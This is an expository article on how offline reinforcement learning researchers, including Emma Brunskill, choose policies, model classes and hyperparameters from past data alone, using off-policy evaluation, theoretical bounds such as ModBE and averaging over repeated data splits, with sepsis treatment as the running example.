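# Emma Brunskill on hyperparameter and model selection for offline reinforcement learning

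## Choosing a decision policy from past data alone

Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, is a branch of machine learning that uses records of past decisions and their outcomes to learn how to make a series of decisions, without any new trials. One much-studied application is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors in intensive care decide repeatedly whether to give antibiotics, whether to raise blood pressure with drugs called vasopressors, and whether to ventilate the patient mechanically, and hospitals record these decisions and what followed. The sepsis dataset that researchers often use, from the MIMIC intensive-care records, covers about 14,000 patients, according to *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022). A learning algorithm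 can search such records for a treatment rule that would do better than the doctors did.

Different algorithms, and even one algorithm with different settings, produce very different decision rules from the same records. An engineer could try each rule on a laboratory robot and keep the best, but a hospital cannot do this with patients, so it has to choose a rule using only the records.

Emma Brunskill is a computer scientist at Stanford University whose work on reinforcement learning is motivated by applications in education and health. In her research statement, *Emma Brunskill*, she writes that such applications lack good simulators and have limited data, and that many "do not yet or may never allow for online experimentation".

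### Policies, values and settings

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it can specify either a single action or a probability for each possible action. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the records, here the doctors' practice. A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards, such as one patient's stay. The *state* is the patient's condition at one moment, and the *reward* is a number that scores what happened next.

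Researchers can't freely test treatment rules on real patients, so Nie and colleagues, including Brunskill, ran their sepsis experiments on a simulator. Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. Three treatments can each be on or off, which gives eight possible actions. The reward is −1 if the patient dies, which happens when at least three vital signs are out of range, and +1 if the patient goes home, which happens when all four are normal and all treatments have stopped. The reward for every other step is 0.

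The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. The *value* of a policy is the average return it would produce. *Regret* is the value of a comparison policy, usually the best one, minus the value of the chosen policy.

The *Q-function* of a policy $\pi$, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, gives the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Its value now must equal the reward plus the discounted value one step later. The *Bellman operator* turns this requirement into a calculation that applies to any function $Q$:

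$$(T^\pi Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')) \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the average runs over everything that may follow from $s$ and $a$. The operator leaves the true $Q^\pi$ unchanged. For any other function, the gap between $Q$ and $T^\pi Q$ is the *Bellman error*. Replacing $Q(s',\pi(s'))$ with the highest Q-value available in $s'$ gives an operator for the best policy instead of a given one, and many learning algorithms look for a function with a small Bellman error under that operator.

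A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone fixes before training, such as the size of a neural network or how closely the policy must keep to what the doctors did. An *algorithm-hyperparameter pair* is one learning algorithm with one full choice of its settings, and each pair yields a candidate policy. Nie and colleagues trained as many as 540 pairs on the sepsis simulator. Changing only the settings of a single algorithm, MBS-QI, moved the performance of its policies between about −12 and −3. (The paper's returns are evidently scaled up from the ±1 reward.)

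### Why held-out data do not settle the choice

This kind of choice is routine in supervised learning, where a model predicts a known answer. To predict which sepsis patients will die, for example, an analyst trains the candidate models on one group of patients, the *training set*, and tests them on the rest, the *validation set*. Each validation patient's outcome is known and doesn't depend on which model makes the prediction, so the analyst can count each model's errors and keep the model with the fewest.

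A treatment policy changes what happens to the patient. If a candidate policy would have given vasopressors to someone who received none, the record doesn't show how that patient would have fared. Brunskill (2022), in *Batch / Offline RL Policy Evaluation*, a set of slides for her Stanford course, calls such data "censored" because they include outcomes only for the decisions someone made. Splitting the data still guards against a policy that only fits the quirks of its training patients, but the validation set has no correct answers to count errors against.

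Held-out Bellman error is a poor substitute because a small error only shows that a Q-function is consistent with its policy. The Q-function of a terrible policy can have a Bellman error of zero. The error is also hard to estimate. The Bellman operator averages over possible next states, but each recorded step contains only one, so the squared gap in the data mixes the Bellman error with chance variation between patients.

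The analyst therefore needs *off-policy evaluation* (OPE), which uses data produced by one policy to estimate how well another would do. OPE depends on *coverage*, which is how well the records include the states and actions that the new policy would visit. If doctors never gave vasopressors in some state, the analyst cannot learn from the records what vasopressors would do there. Brunskill warns in *Batch / Offline RL Policy Learning* (2022), a later lecture in the course, that analysts who wrongly assume coverage can choose a policy that has a high estimate but does poorly in use. OPE also requires the records to include any factor that affects both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, for reasons missing from the records, the treatment will look harmful.

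### Weighted importance sampling

*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) keeps the recorded trajectories as they are and changes how much each one counts. A trajectory counts for more if the candidate policy $\pi_e$ was likelier than the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ to make the same decisions. For trajectory $i$, the analyst multiplies the ratios of the two probabilities over all steps, and then takes a weighted average of the returns $G_i$:

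$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \mathrm{WIS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

(The appendix of Nie and colleagues prints a further factor of $1/n$, apparently a slip.)

In an invented example, doctors made two decisions for each of three patients. At each decision, they gave a vasopressor with probability 0.5, and the candidate policy would give one with probability 0.8. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for each vasopressor given and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for each one withheld.

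| Patient | Decisions | Return | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | give, give | +1 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 |
| B | give, withhold | −1 | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 |
| C | withhold, withhold | +1 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

The weighted returns add up to 2.08 and the weights to 3.36, so the estimate is about 0.62, compared with a plain average of 0.33 for the doctors. Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight, and gives 0.69. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many datasets, but it varies more from one dataset to the next.

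The bias of WIS is clear with patient B alone. The weight cancels, so the estimate is −1 for every policy that could have produced B's treatment, however unlikely that treatment is under the policy. WIS is undefined for a policy that always withholds first and then gives, because none of the three patients received that sequence and all the weights are zero.

The problem gets worse with longer stays. Brunskill's slides give the example of a policy that always takes actions that the behaviour policy took one time in ten. Each step then multiplies the weight by ten, so after ten steps a single patient has a weight of ten billion and can determine the whole estimate.

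### An early test in a fractions game

Short trajectories and randomised data avoid most of these difficulties, and an early project of Brunskill's had both. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), Mandel, Liu, Brunskill and colleagues wanted an automatic teacher for Refraction, a puzzle game that teaches fractions. The teacher would pick the next concept for each player at six points in the game. They had logs of 11,300 players for whom the game had picked concepts at random, with 4,500 features describing play at each point. To choose a student model, they had to decide which features to use, how to compress them, and how many hidden states of mind to assume.

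Such a model is usually judged by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to held-out data, but here likelihood was a poor guide to policy quality. As the researchers raised the number of hidden states in one model from 5 to 20, held-out likelihood kept rising, while the estimated reward of the resulting policy peaked sharply at 10. The larger models described the players better, but in ways that did not help in choosing the next concept.

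The researchers scored the policies directly with ordinary importance sampling, rejecting the weighted form because it is biased. They also held out whole periods of time rather than random players, so that a policy would not score well just because it suited one school holiday.

Then they ran four policies live, with 500 players each. The policy with the best offline score earned 32% more reward, measured in concepts completed, than either a random order or the game designers' order. All four live averages fell within the ranges estimated offline. This is direct evidence that a policy chosen from past records can work well with real people, though this was a relatively easy case because each player faced only six decisions and the recorded actions had been chosen at random. They never ran most of the candidates live, so the trial could not show whether a rejected one would have done better.

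### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) works on single steps instead of whole trajectories. It estimates the Q-function of the candidate policy by repeated regression. The analyst starts with an estimate $Q_0$ that is zero everywhere. For each recorded step, the analyst computes a target: the reward plus the discounted current estimate for the next state, using the action that the candidate policy, not the doctor, would take there. The next estimate is the function that comes closest to these targets:

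$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \left( f(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q_k(s', \pi(s')) \right)^2$$

In the sepsis case, the algorithm learns in the first round only which final steps end in death or discharge. Each later round carries that information one step further back. After enough rounds, the policy's score is the average of $Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over the patients' first recorded states $s_0$. The set $F$ is the *model class*, the functions a learning algorithm can choose its estimate from, such as all neural networks with a certain architecture.

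FQE can join the start of one patient's stay to the end of another's, and it doesn't multiply together more ratios as the stay gets longer. But it needs assumptions that importance sampling doesn't. The state must contain everything that matters for the future (the Markov assumption), and $F$ must contain functions close to the truth. When the policy picks an action that doctors seldom took, FQE has to extrapolate to compute the target, and later rounds build on that extrapolation.

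Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) studied hyperparameter selection as a problem in its own right in *Offline Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with FQE as their main tool. They objected that researchers tuned supposedly offline algorithms by running the policies in the real environment. They also separated selection from evaluation, since an estimator that overrates every policy by the same amount is inaccurate but still picks the best one. They therefore judged scoring methods by how well they ordered the policies and by "regret @ k", the gap between the best policy of all and the best among the $k$ with the highest scores.

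For each of ten simulated control tasks, they trained 256 policies, estimated each policy's value from the data, and then ran it for 100 episodes to find its actual value. The Q-functions learned during training overestimated policy values nearly everywhere. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, the algorithm D4PG, which does not keep a policy near the recorded behaviour, had the highest estimated values but the lowest actual ones. Re-estimating the values with fitted Q evaluation (FQE) reduced the errors. For the two algorithms that stay near the recorded behaviour, the rank correlation between estimated and actual value rose above 0.9 on most tasks, but for D4PG on the humanoid tasks it stayed low. Ranking policies by average Bellman-type error worked poorly throughout.

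Paine and colleagues concluded that offline selection was feasible. But their data were easier to work with than a hospital's, because most tasks had thousands of episodes, saved from entire training runs of artificial agents and including both failures and successes.

### The evaluator needs tuning too

FQE has its own hyperparameters, including network size, learning rate and training length, so using it to choose hyperparameters raises the same problem again. An analyst would need the true policy values to know which FQE settings estimate them most accurately, and those values are unavailable. Paine and colleagues used one default configuration for all tasks. They varied only the number of training steps, on their simplest group of tasks, and found the rankings fairly stable. They left the tuning of FQE as an open problem.

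An experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests how much can depend on the choice of evaluator. They tested several evaluators with their selection procedure, which averages scores over repeated splits of the data. The experiment used a version of the sepsis simulator that hides the patient's glucose level and diabetes status from the policy.

| Evaluator | Network width | Learning rate | Passes over the data | True return of the selected pair |
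|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | 64 | 0.0003 | 20 | 2.84 |
| FQE | 64 | 0.0003 | 50 | −20.88 |
| FQE | 128 | 0.0003 | 20 | −75.26 |
| WIS | – | – | – | 6.75 |

The best available pair earned 7.86. Doubling the width of the evaluator's network turned a tolerable choice into a very poor one. The hidden variables break the Markov assumption, which makes this a hard case for FQE, and Nie and colleagues expect FQE to do better where the assumption holds. Still, an analyst without the simulator would have had no true returns with which to compare the three FQE settings.

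WIS has fewer settings but does not avoid the problem entirely. Hospital records do not include the probability with which a doctor chose each treatment, so the analyst has to estimate $\pi_b$ with another model. Some of Brunskill's later work combines several evaluators instead of relying on one.

### Neighbouring problems that allow live learning

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) considers the case where past data can be supplemented with a fixed amount of interaction with the real environment. Its method uses that interaction both to test candidate policies and to train them further. After each live round, it forecasts how good the current policy could become, adds a margin for uncertainty, and switches to another candidate if that one's optimistic forecast is higher. Methods from 2021 and 2022 used live interaction only for testing.

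In the conference version of this work, *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) use FQE only to decide which candidates to try first, because its estimates could be far from the true values even when correlated with them. A bad offline score then wastes some trials, whereas in the purely offline problem it can determine which policy the patients get.

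*Calibration models*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, are used to tune an agent that will keep learning after deployment. The analyst learns a model of the environment from the logs, lets the agent learn inside that model under each hyperparameter setting, and keeps the setting that works best there. The analyst scores each setting on the agent's whole course of learning rather than on a finished policy.

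Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, applied the idea at a water treatment plant in Alberta. Models that draw on the most similar recorded moments generally ranked the agent's learning rates correctly, while neural-network models did poorly. But the agent only predicted sensor readings, without affecting the plant, so Coblin and colleagues could check the choice by replaying held-out records. That check is not available when the agent's decisions change what happens next.

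## What can be guaranteed when choosing a model class

Estimating values from hospital records requires first choosing a model class. Linear functions of blood pressure and heart rate may be too simple to show which treatments work. A large neural network can represent far more patterns, but it needs more data to find the right one. In supervised learning, theorems guarantee that choosing a class using held-out data works nearly as well as knowing the best class in advance. Such a guarantee is called an *oracle inequality*, after an imaginary adviser, the *oracle*, who knows the best class.

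In *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2021), Jonathan Lee, George Tucker, Ofir Nachum and Bo Dai investigated whether the same guarantee is possible for policies learned from past data. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Brunskill was not an author, but she co-wrote its successor.

### Three sources of regret

The paper studies *contextual bandits*, problems with only one decision per patient. The analyst has $n$ records, each with a patient's state $x$, the treatment $a$ and the reward. A one-step problem is the simplest case of a many-step problem, so a guarantee that fails for one step cannot hold in general for many.

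Each linear model class describes a state and action with $d$ numbers called *features*, written $\phi(x,a)$, and predicts the reward as a weighted sum of them. The learning algorithm estimates the weights by regression, then subtracts a penalty from each treatment's predicted reward. The penalty is larger where the records contain fewer similar cases. The algorithm chooses the treatment with the highest penalised prediction.

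Lee and colleagues proved a bound on the regret of the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ against any comparison policy $\pi$. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

$$\epsilon(\pi,\hat\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x,\pi(x)) \rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

The first term is the *approximation error*, the gap between the true average rewards and the predictions of the best-fitting function in the class. The factor $\sqrt{d/n}$ reflects *statistical complexity*, because a class with more features needs more records.

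The last factor measures coverage. The matrix $V$ summarises the features that occur in the records, and the factor is large when $\pi$ chooses treatments whose features are rare in them. If every drug has one feature of its own, the factor for a drug with $n_a$ records is about $\sqrt{n/n_a}$, and the second term becomes $\sqrt{d/n_a}$, so adding records of other drugs does not improve the estimate for this one. Because of the penalty, only the coverage of the comparison policy matters, so the bound can be useful even if doctors never tried some of the worse treatments.

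With $M$ classes to choose from, each class $k$ has its own bound of this form, with its own approximation error, number of features and coverage. Call this bound $B_k$. The analyst would like to do about as well as the smallest of them:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\hat\pi) \le \tilde{O}\left( \min(B_1, \ldots, B_M) \right)$$

Here $\tilde{O}$ hides the constants and logarithmic factors. This is the oracle inequality that Lee and colleagues wanted.

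### Why no method can balance all three

They proved that no algorithm can achieve it in general, even for *nested* classes, where each class keeps all the features of the one before and adds more. Their theorem concerns a particular collection of nested linear classes. For any factor $\alpha$, however large, there is a dataset size $n$, of order $\alpha^2$, at which every selection algorithm has expected regret of at least $\alpha$ times the oracle's bound on some problem. The oracle's bound is the minimum in the formula above.

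The proof uses two treatments and ignores differences between patients. Suppose doctors have given a standard drug very often and a rare drug only four times. The standard drug's average reward is −0.25, and the rare drug's is either −0.5 (worse) or 0 (better). Individual rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

The mean of four such rewards has a standard error of 0.5, as large as the gap between the two possibilities, so the analyst can't reliably tell from the records which one is true. Any algorithm has an expected regret of at least $1/(8\sqrt{n_2})$ in one of the two cases, where $n_2$ is the number of rare-drug records. With four records, this bound is 0.0625.

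The analyst has two model classes. The small class has a single weight, for the standard drug, and always predicts 0 for the rare drug. The large class has a weight for each drug. If the rare drug's true average is 0, the small class is exactly right, even with no records of that drug. If the average is −0.5, the large class is right, and the best policy is to give the standard drug, which the records cover well. In both cases, the oracle's bound is at most $2/\sqrt{n_1}$, where $n_1$ is the number of standard-drug records.

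| Standard-drug records | Oracle's bound | Unavoidable regret in one of the cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.0625 | about 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.0625 | about 31 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0625 | about 313 |

Adding records of the standard drug shrinks the oracle's bound but provides no information about the rare drug. The analyst would need to know the rare drug's average to know which model class is right.

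The theorem concerns particular classes and very unbalanced data, so it doesn't rule out good selection in other cases. But hospital records could easily be this unbalanced where doctors follow a standard protocol. Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy had shown in 2020 that an analyst can choose almost optimally among estimators of a single policy's value, if the estimators have a suitable order. Choosing among policies is harder, as the theorem shows, because the records may cover each policy differently.

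### What remains possible

Lee and colleagues found that guarantees become possible again if the analyst gives up one of the three requirements.

If every class can represent the true rewards, approximation error is zero, and the analyst can compute each treatment's penalised prediction under every class and choose the treatment with the highest one. This works because each penalised prediction is probably below the true reward, so the highest is the most informative. The method can use different classes for different patients, and its regret matches the best class's $\sqrt{d_k/n}$ times coverage, up to a logarithmic factor. If the classes are not exact, the bound includes the sum of the errors of all $M$ classes, so one bad class can make the guarantee useless.

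Alternatively, the analyst can accept a bound that depends on the worst-covered treatments, not just those of the comparison policy. Two methods then balance approximation error against complexity. The first, SLOPE, adapts a method by Su et al. and requires nested classes. It estimates the value of each candidate policy under every class and puts an interval around each estimate, with wider intervals for larger classes. It then chooses the smallest class whose interval shares a common value with the intervals of all larger classes. If a small class's interval doesn't overlap with the others, the class is probably too simple. SLOPE uses the chosen class's estimate for each policy and selects the policy with the highest estimate. Its regret is at most 12 times the best class's bound, in which the estimation error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d_k/n}$.

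The second method is ordinary hold-out. The analyst fits each class to part of the data and keeps the one that predicts the remaining rewards with the smallest squared error. This comparison makes sense because, with only one decision, the recorded reward is a correct target for predicting the recorded treatment's reward. But the guarantee includes an extra term that shrinks only as $n_{\text{out}}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of held-out records. Halving this term takes 16 times as many held-out records, compared with four times as many for a term in $1/\sqrt{n}$.

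The hold-out bound also grows with the *concentrability coefficient* $C(\mu)$. This is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy would give a treatment and the probability that the behaviour policy gave it. If doctors gave some drug to one in 100 patients of a certain kind, the coefficient is at least 100.

The remaining option, ignoring statistical complexity, is trivial: the analyst can keep enlarging the class until it contains the truth.

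In a simulation with 100 features, of which only the first 30 affected the reward, SLOPE and hold-out both eventually matched the best class. Hold-out did consistently better on small datasets, even though its guaranteed rate of convergence is slower. Lee and colleagues left open why this happened.

### Held-out error over many steps

*Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2022, with Brunskill as fifth author) extended the work to problems with many decisions. Its main example of a learning algorithm is *fitted Q-iteration* (FQI), which resembles FQE but computes each target with the action that looks best in the next state, not the action of a given policy. For a problem with $H$ steps, FQI works backwards from the last step, producing an estimate $f_h$ for each step $h$.

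Hold-out runs into trouble here because the target is no longer just a recorded reward. It also includes $f_{h+1}(x')$, the candidate's own estimate of the best value available in the next state $x'$. With deterministic rewards, as in the paper, the expected squared error on held-out data has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \left( f_h(x,a) - r - f_{h+1}(x') \right)^2 \right] = \lVert f_h - T f_{h+1} \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[ \mathrm{Var}\left( f_{h+1}(x') \mid x,a \right) \right]$$

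The first part is the squared Bellman error, averaged over the recorded states and actions. When coverage is good, a policy with a small total Bellman error must have small regret. The second part is the variance of the candidate's next-step values, which does not measure an error.

In an invented example, a patient is equally likely to recover or decline, and there is no immediate reward. Candidate A gives recovery a value of 10 and decline a value of 0, and correctly predicts the average, 5. Candidate B's class is too coarse to distinguish the two outcomes, so it gives both a value of 5, but predicts 7 instead of 5.

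| Candidate | Prediction now | Next-step value | Squared Bellman error | Variance | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 or 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 7 | always 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

An analyst using hold-out would pick B. More data would not help, because the variance term doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The analyst could estimate the average target with a separate regression, but would then have to choose a model class for that regression too.

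### How ModBE compares classes

The solution that Lee and colleagues proposed is ModBE (Model Selection via Bellman Error), which compares classes on identical targets. The analyst supplies a nested sequence of classes and a learning algorithm such as FQI, and randomly divides the data into 80% for training and 20% for validation. ModBE then works as follows:

1. Run the learning algorithm with the smallest class, which gives an estimate $f_h$ for each step.
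2. Use these estimates to compute the targets $r + f_{h+1}(x')$.
3. Fit each larger class to the same targets by regression, which gives new functions $g_h$.
4. Compare the squared errors of $f_h$ and $g_h$ on the validation data. If a larger class wins by more than a set tolerance at any step, reject the current class, move up to the next one in the sequence, and repeat the process from step 1 with that class.
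5. If no larger class wins by that much, stop and return the policy that chooses the action with the highest $f_h$.

Suppose the current class gives next-step values of 0 or 10, as candidate A does, but predicts 7 for the current step. Its loss is 29, the sum of a squared Bellman error of 4 and a variance of 25. A larger class fitted to the same targets can predict 5, with a loss of 25. The variance is the same in both losses, so the difference of 4 is exactly the reduction in squared Bellman error.

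The tolerance allows for differences that could arise by chance. It grows with the complexity of the classes and shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

The guarantee relies on a property called *completeness*. A class is complete if applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Let $F_{k_*}$ be the smallest complete class in the sequence, and let $|F_{k_*}|$ be the number of functions in it. With FQI as the learning algorithm, ModBE's regret is, with high probability, at most of order

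$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\mu)\, H^3 \log |F_{k_*}|}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. In a many-step problem, $C(\mu)$ compares how often any policy would reach a state and action with how often they occur in the data. This is the same dependence on complexity and data as FQI would achieve if the analyst had known the right class from the start.

The proof has two cases. If ModBE reaches $F_{k_*}$, it stops there because no larger class can improve on $F_{k_*}$ by more than the tolerance. If it stops earlier, the class it chose must have performed nearly as well as $F_{k_*}$ in the comparison, so choosing it adds little error. When no class in the sequence is complete, a similar bound holds with an added term for approximation error.

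This guarantee has a fast rate because it relies on a *one-sided* test. A simpler proof would put a margin of error on both sides of each measured loss. Those margins shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and regret scales with the square root of the squared Bellman error, so the regret would shrink only as $n^{-1/4}$.

Lee and colleagues instead used the fact that the difference between two losses becomes less noisy as the two functions get closer. They only needed to show that a function's true excess loss is at most about twice its measured excess loss, plus a term of order $1/n$. Taking the square root gives regret of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. If complexity divided by $n$ is 0.0001, this rate gives 0.01, ignoring constants, while a rate of order $1/n^{1/4}$ gives 0.1.

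### Experiments with ModBE

Lee and colleagues compared ModBE with hold-out in three simulated problems. The first was a contextual bandit with 200 features, of which 30 mattered, and ten model classes that used between 15 and 200 of the features. Over 10 trials, ModBE and hold-out both matched the best class, while SLOPE did worse because it confused classes of similar size.

The other two were the standard control tasks CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and MountainCar, where it drives an underpowered car out of a valley. The model classes were neural networks with 10, 50, 1,000, 5,000, 25,000 or 50,000 hidden units. The researchers trained the networks with DQN, a deep-learning relative of FQI, and ran 20 trials. They set the tolerance to a simple ratio of network width to $n$ and did not tune it.

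On CartPole, ModBE and hold-out both matched the best model class. On MountainCar, both had difficulty matching it, but ModBE did clearly better than hold-out.

These results are encouraging, but they don't test the main argument for ModBE. Both control tasks are deterministic, so each state and action leads to only one next state and the variance term is zero. In the bandit, all classes predict the same recorded rewards, so noise affects them equally. Lee and colleagues suspected that hold-out failed on MountainCar because the networks were imperfectly trained, and suggested future tests in more random environments.

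### Limits of the guarantee

ModBE's guarantee requires the data to cover everything that any policy might do, which is a demanding requirement for hospital records. If doctors never withheld antibiotics from the sickest patients, $C(\mu)$ would be infinite. Some newer learning algorithms require coverage only of a good policy, but Lee and colleagues did not try to extend their guarantee to this weaker condition, citing the theorem in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* that rules out such a selection guarantee even for one-step problems.

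The classes must also be nested, so the theory doesn't cover a choice between a neural network and a set of decision trees, for example. Lee and colleagues showed that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. They described a family of problems with two non-nested classes, each containing only one function per step. One of the two is always complete, but any algorithm that reliably achieves low regret needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. An oracle's bound would not depend on the number of states.

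ModBE selects only the size of the model class. It can't choose a learning rate or batch size, and it works only with algorithms that try to minimise Bellman error. The paper lists both restrictions as open problems. Tournaments between Q-functions can handle other hyperparameters, but their error bound shrinks more slowly as the dataset grows, and they need even stronger data coverage.

### Bellman error or policy evaluation?

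Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues defended a more general use of Bellman error in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023). Their method, Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV), uses a separate regression to estimate each candidate's average target, then measures how far the candidate is from that estimate. Ordinary validation can tune this regression because its targets stay fixed. In the example above, SBV would ideally recover A's average target of 5 and give A an error of zero.

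Unlike ModBE, SBV can compare Q-functions from classes that are not nested. On four Atari video games, its top five policies scored between 65% and 95% on a scale from the worst possible selection to the best. FQE scored between 34% and 98%, though the researchers ran it on only one dataset per game. SBV needs good data coverage and some candidates with low Bellman error. It also took almost a week per Atari dataset on six high-end graphics processors.

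Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, selecting a policy takes no less data than evaluating one, because a reliable selection method can also be used for evaluation. An analyst could use the method to choose between a policy and an artificial alternative with a known reward, then adjust that reward until the choice switches, which reveals the policy's value. Without further assumptions, the number of trajectories needed can grow as $A^{H-1}$ for $A$ actions and $H$ steps. For the sepsis simulator, with eight actions and ten steps, that is about 134 million, before accounting for constants and the required accuracy.

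Selecting by Bellman error can require less data than FQE, but only under stronger conditions. The data must cover an optimal policy as well as the candidates, and at least one candidate must have a Q-function close to the optimal one. An analyst usually can't check the second condition from the records. On two Atari games, neither FQE nor the Bellman-error method that Liu and colleagues developed consistently beat choosing a policy at random. Zitovsky and colleagues got better results on the same two games, possibly because they included deeper networks that achieved low Bellman error.

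## Choosing an algorithm and its settings by repeated data splits

ModBE can choose the size of a model class, but an analyst with hospital records also has to choose a learning algorithm, a learning rate, a training length and a degree of caution. Some candidate algorithms don't learn a Q-function, so they have no Bellman error to compare. In a 2022 NeurIPS paper, Nie and colleagues proposed a procedure for this wider choice. It treats each algorithm-hyperparameter pair as a black box that turns records into a policy.

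### Choosing by a policy's own training score

The simplest approach is to train every candidate on all the records and keep the one with the best training figures. Nie and colleagues tried this on Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop forward as fast as possible. They used three sets of records from D4RL, a standard collection of offline RL benchmarks. The "random" records come from an untrained policy, the "medium" records come from a partly trained one, and the "medium-expert" records are half medium and half from an expert policy.

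They trained 36 policies in all. For each set of records, they picked the policy with the lowest *temporal-difference error*, the one-step prediction error that training tries to reduce, and the one with the highest Q-value. Then they ran the chosen policies in the simulator.

| Records | Return, chosen by lowest error | Return, chosen by highest Q-value | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 334 | 334 | 345 |
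| Medium | 1,476 | 2,381 | 2,470 |
| Medium-expert | 328 | 328 | 3,658 |

On the mixed records, which probably resemble real data most closely, both rules chose a policy that earned less than a tenth of the best return. The rank correlations with true performance were slightly negative on the mixed and random records. Choosing by Q-value worked well on the medium records, but an analyst without a simulator couldn't know which case applied. The researchers blame overestimated Q-values, a problem Paine and colleagues had also found.

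Some researchers still select this way. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained policies that decide how long to hold a bus at a stop, so that buses on a route in Chengdu, China, do not bunch together. Their training method needs only GPS records of buses that nobody held, because it treats chance delays as deliberate holds. They ranked the candidate policies by the average value that the *critic*, the Q-function learned during training, gave in the last pass over the data. In a simulator, the rank correlation between this score and the policies' actual return was 0.67.

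This case was easier than Hopper. The candidates fell into two clear groups, and the policies in one had learned nothing useful, so even a rough score could separate the groups. The critics also underestimated every candidate's return, which harms a ranking less than overestimating only the bad candidates.

Shen and colleagues used the score only to draw up a shortlist. Following the workflow of Paine and colleagues, they proposed that a bus company run the top five policies on the real route and keep the best, an option a hospital doesn't have. In the simulator, the variation in the gaps between buses was 98 seconds under one of the five, close to the 96 seconds under the best policy of all. The other four ranged from 111 to 125 seconds, mostly with shorter holds. For their main results, Shen and colleagues tuned the settings in the simulator instead.

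### How one split can decide the winner

Scoring each policy on held-out records with a separate evaluator keeps selection from favoring a policy because its own value estimate is too high. But if the records contain few trajectories, the result can depend on how they are split between training and validation. If successful trajectories are rare, they may all land in the validation set, where no algorithm can learn from them, or all in the training set, leaving the evaluator without evidence that a good policy is good.

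Nie and colleagues tested six algorithm-hyperparameter pairs on the sepsis simulator, using records of 1,000 patients and ten random splits. The estimated value of a pair's policy varied widely from split to split, and for most pairs the true value did too. A different split changes the evaluator as well as the test cases, because FQE fits a new Q-function to each validation set and WIS weights each trajectory relative to the others in the set. In supervised learning, the way of counting errors stays the same across splits.

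They also proved that, for some decision problems and datasets, choosing an algorithm by one split has a substantial probability of picking a bad one that earns much less reward than the best. Choosing by the average score over many splits picks the best algorithm with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of splits grows.

The proof uses a chain of six states. Each episode starts in the first state and lasts six steps. At each step the policy can move up or down the chain, and moving down from the first state means staying there. The reward is 1/6 for each step in the first state, 201 for reaching the last state, and 0 in between. A policy that stays in the first state therefore earns 1, and a policy that always moves up earns 201.

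The records are 200 episodes in which a coin flip decided each move. Three of them go straight to the top. The candidates are six algorithms that plan between one and six steps ahead. Only the six-step planner plans far enough ahead to count the final reward, and the others stay at the bottom.

The analyst puts half of the episodes in the training set and scores the policies on the other half by ordinary importance sampling. The six-step planner needs at least one of the three good episodes in the training set to learn the route, and the evaluator needs at least one in the validation set to show that the route pays. The probability that all three land in the training set is

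$$\frac{100}{200} \times \frac{99}{199} \times \frac{98}{198} \approx 0.123$$

and the probability that all three land in the validation set is the same. One split therefore fails with probability 24.6%, and the analyst then deploys a policy that earns 1 instead of 201. The paper notes that an uneven split can be worse. Working this out for 80% training and 20% validation data, which the paper does not do, gives a failure probability of about 52%.

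Averaging helps because the six-step planner's estimated value is at least 128 on a successful split, while the policy that stays at the bottom can never score above 64. If at least half of the splits succeed, the planner must have the higher average. Each split succeeds with probability 75.4%, so this is almost certain with enough splits.

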